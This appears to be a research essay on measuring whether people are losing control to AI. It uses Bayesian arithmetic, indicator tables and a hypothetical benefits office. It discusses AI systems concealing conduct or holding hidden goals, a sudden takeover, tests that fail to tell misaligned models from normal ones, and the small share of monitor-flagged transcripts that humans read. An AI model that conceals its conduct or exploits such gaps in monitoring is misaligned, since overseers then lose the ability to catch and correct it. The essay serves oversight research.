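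Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that Narayanan and Kapoor would consider their framework to have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI" arrived and came into use within a decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The framework might survive if AGI took longer. This tests how fast AI changes the world, but people could keep or lose control whether the change is fast or slow.

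### Why rising delegation is weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. To compare the gradual path with adaptation, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation on the gradual path ÷ its probability under adaptation)

Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and thinks delegation has a 0.9 probability of rising under either view. All the probabilities in this example are assumptions. If delegation rises, she multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, which is 1, so they stay the same.

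Suppose reviewers catch some share of seeded errors, and the probability of that share falling is 0.6 on the gradual path and 0.3 under adaptation. A fall would double the odds of the gradual path, raising its probability from 50% to 67%, or from 20% to 33%. If the share does not fall, a starting probability of 50% should drop to 36%, because that result had a probability of 0.4 on the gradual path and 0.7 under adaptation.

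A second city with the same result would double the odds again only if it were independent evidence. If both cities bought their software from the same supplier and cut staff in the same recession, the second result might be almost certain given the first, and the odds should stay close to 2 to 1.

The sudden path can become less probable even if no observation contradicts it. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of one third for each of the three views, and thinks a fall in the number of errors caught has a probability of 0.6 on the gradual path and 0.3 on each of the other two. After a fall, the gradual path has a probability of 50%, and the other two have 25% each.

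### Which measures exist today

Companies and researchers follow AI capability closely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. They know much less about human influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found no widely accepted way to track the loss of human decision-making.

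Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and the state, which make up the first five rows of this table.

| Measure | Who collects it now |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | National statistical offices; two universities, Groningen and California at Davis, compile it across countries |
| AI's share of GDP, major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending that nobody supervises | No accepted measure |
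| Share of widely consumed content that AI made | No accepted measure |
| How common and deep relationships with AI are, and how AI influences its users | Occasional studies, such as that by Sharma and colleagues |
| Complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policy and security, and whether democratic methods still change outcomes | Laws are public, but there is no accepted measure of AI's role |
| Public revenue from human work | The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes revenue by type of tax |
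| Jumps in capability | Epoch AI and METR |
| Concealed conduct by AI systems | AI companies, which mostly choose what to disclose, and some outside testers |
| Seeded errors that people catch | Airport security and clinical laboratories, but no published test of people who review AI agents at AI companies |
| Ability to work without the system | No accepted measure |

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence passes from one area to another, for example through AI's part in lobbying. They point out that many of these systems have no outside reference point for how well they serve people. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public dashboard, is an attempt to gather such indicators in one place.

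The share of public revenue that comes from income tax on wages and social security contributions is a rough measure of how much a government depends on human work. If that share fell from half to a tenth, it would show only that the government needed workers' money less. Telling the paths apart would also require a measure of how much attention the government gave voters in the following years. The gradual path predicts that this attention would decline, and adaptation predicts that it would not.

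Moon and Boudreaux propose counting *decisive coalitions*, which are groups that can settle a decision. In a nine-member council that decides by majority, any five members form a minimal coalition, because four would not be enough. If a new rule required planning software to approve every budget, each minimal coalition would consist of five councillors and the software. Moon and Boudreaux would track how these coalitions are distributed, how large they are, and who or what belongs to them.

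In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so who belongs to the minimal coalitions matters as much as how many there are. The voting rules can also hide people's loss of control. The council might still pass budgets by five votes to four while the software chose which three budgets it saw. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control* and treat it as a separate way for people to lose influence.

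### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, already runs seeded-error tests. Its software adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. American clinical laboratories must also test samples whose correct results are withheld from them.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommends that AI companies plant failures to test the people who review AI agents. Apollo has tested the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but found no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

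They recommend planting flaws throughout the work agents do, not only in the part that reaches a person. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. If staff chose those 50 at random, a flagged transcript would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read. Automated filters choose them, so a serious case should have a better chance, but Anthropic has not tested the filters extensively. A reviewer might therefore recognise every planted flaw she reads but see only a tiny fraction of those planted.

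The benefits office would need to compare full years to get a clear result. With 50 planted mistakes a month, a drop in the monthly catch rate from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. Over a year, the office would plant 600 mistakes and could estimate the catch rate to within about 4 percentage points, so the same drop from one year to the next would be hard to dismiss as chance.

The kinds of mistakes the office plants also matter. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Caseworkers may have different weaknesses, but the office should at least delete a child from some households' claims as well as change the rent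 in others. Litvak does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the office would not know how its planted errors compare with those in real claims.

Even a long-running programme can produce poor data. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that airports' records of the fictional weapons were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because their software was incompatible. TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items, and in 2015 it decided that earlier results from one such programme were unreliable and probably overstated screeners' performance. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests of AI reviewers to overstate performance too, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

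Most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. A test inside a working office would be more realistic but would still measure only part of the job. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends such tests to find out whether people are just signing off on AI decisions. A reader replied that these tests mostly cover failures the tester expects and leave out institutional ones, such as managers who fear liability and do nothing. Robodebt would have passed a test of whether officials could spot its flaw, because some of its lawyers had spotted it before the scheme began.

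The office therefore also needs to time its response. Pistillo and colleagues divide response time into the time until a monitor raises an alarm, until a person looks, and until someone fixes the problem. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before the run was stopped. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. If 5,000 alarms arrived and reviewers kept checking 50 a week, they would need almost two years, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers.

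### A week without the system

A switch-off test checks whether people could take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low value shows only how much influence people have at the time, not whether they could regain it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to have kept the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

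At the benefits office, ten caseworkers who each decide 12 claims a day by hand could decide 600 in a five-day week, or 29% of the total if 2,100 claims arrive. Three years later, with eight times as many claims, the same people working equally well could decide less than 4%. So the share of claims they could decide mostly shows whether the office has enough staff.

The office can measure its staff's skill by having experienced people from another city recheck those 600 decisions. If nearly all are right, the city can rebuild the department by hiring, because its current staff can train the recruits. If a third are wrong, money alone will not be enough. A week is a better test than a day, since staff can get through a day by postponing the hard claims. During the test, the city would have to keep existing payments running, and restart the software early if families were about to lose their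 homes.

Failure would show only that the office depended on its software. Programmers depend just as heavily on compilers, which turn their code into instructions a computer can run, but they still decide what the software should do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives higher-level programming languages as an example of automation that lets people handle more complicated work while still getting roughly the behaviour they intended.

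### Harmless delegation and early erosion

Chan and colleagues also offer a way to tell useful automation from erosion of control. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They write about automated AI research, but the idea applies to any office. The gap shrinks if software makes fewer mistakes and so needs less checking, or if it frees staff from routine work so they can check more. The gap grows if the software produces decisions faster than anyone can review them, or if staff lose the knowledge they need to find its mistakes.

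Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, one of which tracks the gap directly. For this measure, a company would record what share of AI-produced work had defects and how carefully people had checked each piece. They consider it one of the more demanding measures because the company has to label the work and follow it afterwards.

The share of seeded errors that people catch cannot replace this measure. People miss rare mistakes more often, so better software could lower this catch rate even as its errors harm fewer families. If that often happened under adaptation, the 0.3 in the earlier calculation would be too low. With 0.5 instead, a fall in the catch rate would raise the probability of the gradual path from 50% to only 55%. A fall is much stronger evidence for the gradual path if rechecks also find more wrong decisions reaching families.

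A fall in successful appeals also doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost influence. Suppose 40 of 100 appeals succeed one year and 20 of 100 the next. If independent experts judge that 50 appeals deserved to succeed in the first year and 20 in the second, and those that succeeded were among them, the success rate of well-founded appeals rose from 80% to 100%. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests looking at the quality of reviewers' overrides, how often they refer cases upwards, and whether they could actually change the outcome.

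Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence among the open research questions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that adoption figures rarely capture this difference. It gives the example of a remote control for the universe with no explanation of the buttons, whose owner would have enormous formal power but very little effective control. The essay suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. Caseworkers could write down what they expect the software to decide on ten claims a month. If they were right less and less often, and could not explain afterwards why the software had decided differently, they would be losing their understanding of the system, even if its decisions were good.

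### A sudden event without warning

Chin compares a sudden loss of control to the military coup in Chile in September 1973. The governing coalition's share of the vote had risen from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, so anyone judging by elections would have thought it was getting stronger. The officers planned the coup in secret, but there had been a warning that the election results did not show. An army tank regiment had tried to overthrow the government in June and failed.

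Measures of everyday oversight could be similarly reassuring before an AI takeover. The relevant evidence would be what AI systems do when they believe nobody is checking, which is hard to find out. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

Passing such a test gives little reassurance that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one 80%. A pass lowers the chance of a dangerous hidden goal from 20% to about 17%, while a failure raises it to 50%. Years of passes would lower that chance further only if each test could catch something the others missed.

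If gradual loss of control makes a takeover easier, as on the mixed path, both sets of signs should appear. The mixed path can therefore be tested, because finding only one set would count against it. Suppose the probabilities under each view are as follows, and that the two signs are independent within each view.

| | Gradual | Sudden | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
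| AI systems seriously conceal what they do | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both happen | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Only the fall in caught errors happens | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Only the concealment happens | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Neither happens | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Seeing both would favour the mixed path over the sudden path by 2 to 1, and over the gradual path by 5 to 1. Seeing only one would support the simpler view that predicted it. If the mixed path is right, the worst incidents will also come through access that people granted for ordinary work. Chan and colleagues want companies to keep lists of what AI systems may do without human approval, which would let investigators check this after each incident.

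### Results at the benefits office

Suppose the city starts these tests before it buys the software and continues for ten years, while the office moves from stage 1 to stage 4. Without results from before the change, it will not know whether its caseworkers were ever good at finding mistakes. It should also decide in advance how large a drop in the results would count, so that nobody can explain away a bad one.

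There would be strong evidence against the gradual path if the software decided nearly every claim but humans kept control. Staff would still find the seeded mistakes, decide claims well during the week without the system, and get wrong decisions changed. One well-run office would not be enough, because Kulveit and colleagues predict a general tendency. But if most offices under pressure to cut costs had such results, competition would look much weaker than they think.

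If the results got worse every year, the council published them, and two elections passed without the city hiring staff or limiting the software, that would be evidence against adaptation. The evidence would be less clear if the council had kept the results secret, because voters could not have reacted to figures they never saw. However, a society that adapts well should also find ways to make a council publish them.

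A real outage would test the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh's claim that such weaknesses build up to a collapse would lose support if payments stopped in twenty cities but resumed within days, even in cities whose switch-off results had been getting worse. A failure that spread from city to city and lasted for months would support the claim, but would not show that the collapse was permanent.

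The office would provide little evidence about the sudden path, since the office might run perfectly until a takeover. Better evidence would come from AI companies. If testers could reliably find hidden goals that other researchers had trained into models, even as the models became more capable, concealment would be less of a danger. If each doubling of AI's research ability took longer than the last, a sudden jump would be less likely.

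For the gradual path, the city could also test whether the software itself was causing any decline. If it had twenty branches, it could introduce the software in ten of them, chosen at random, two years before the others. If all twenty branches began catching fewer seeded errors, that would suggest another cause, such as lower pay or higher staff turnover. If only the first ten did, that would be good evidence that delegation was weakening oversight, and the city would still have ten branches where caseworkers decided claims themselves.
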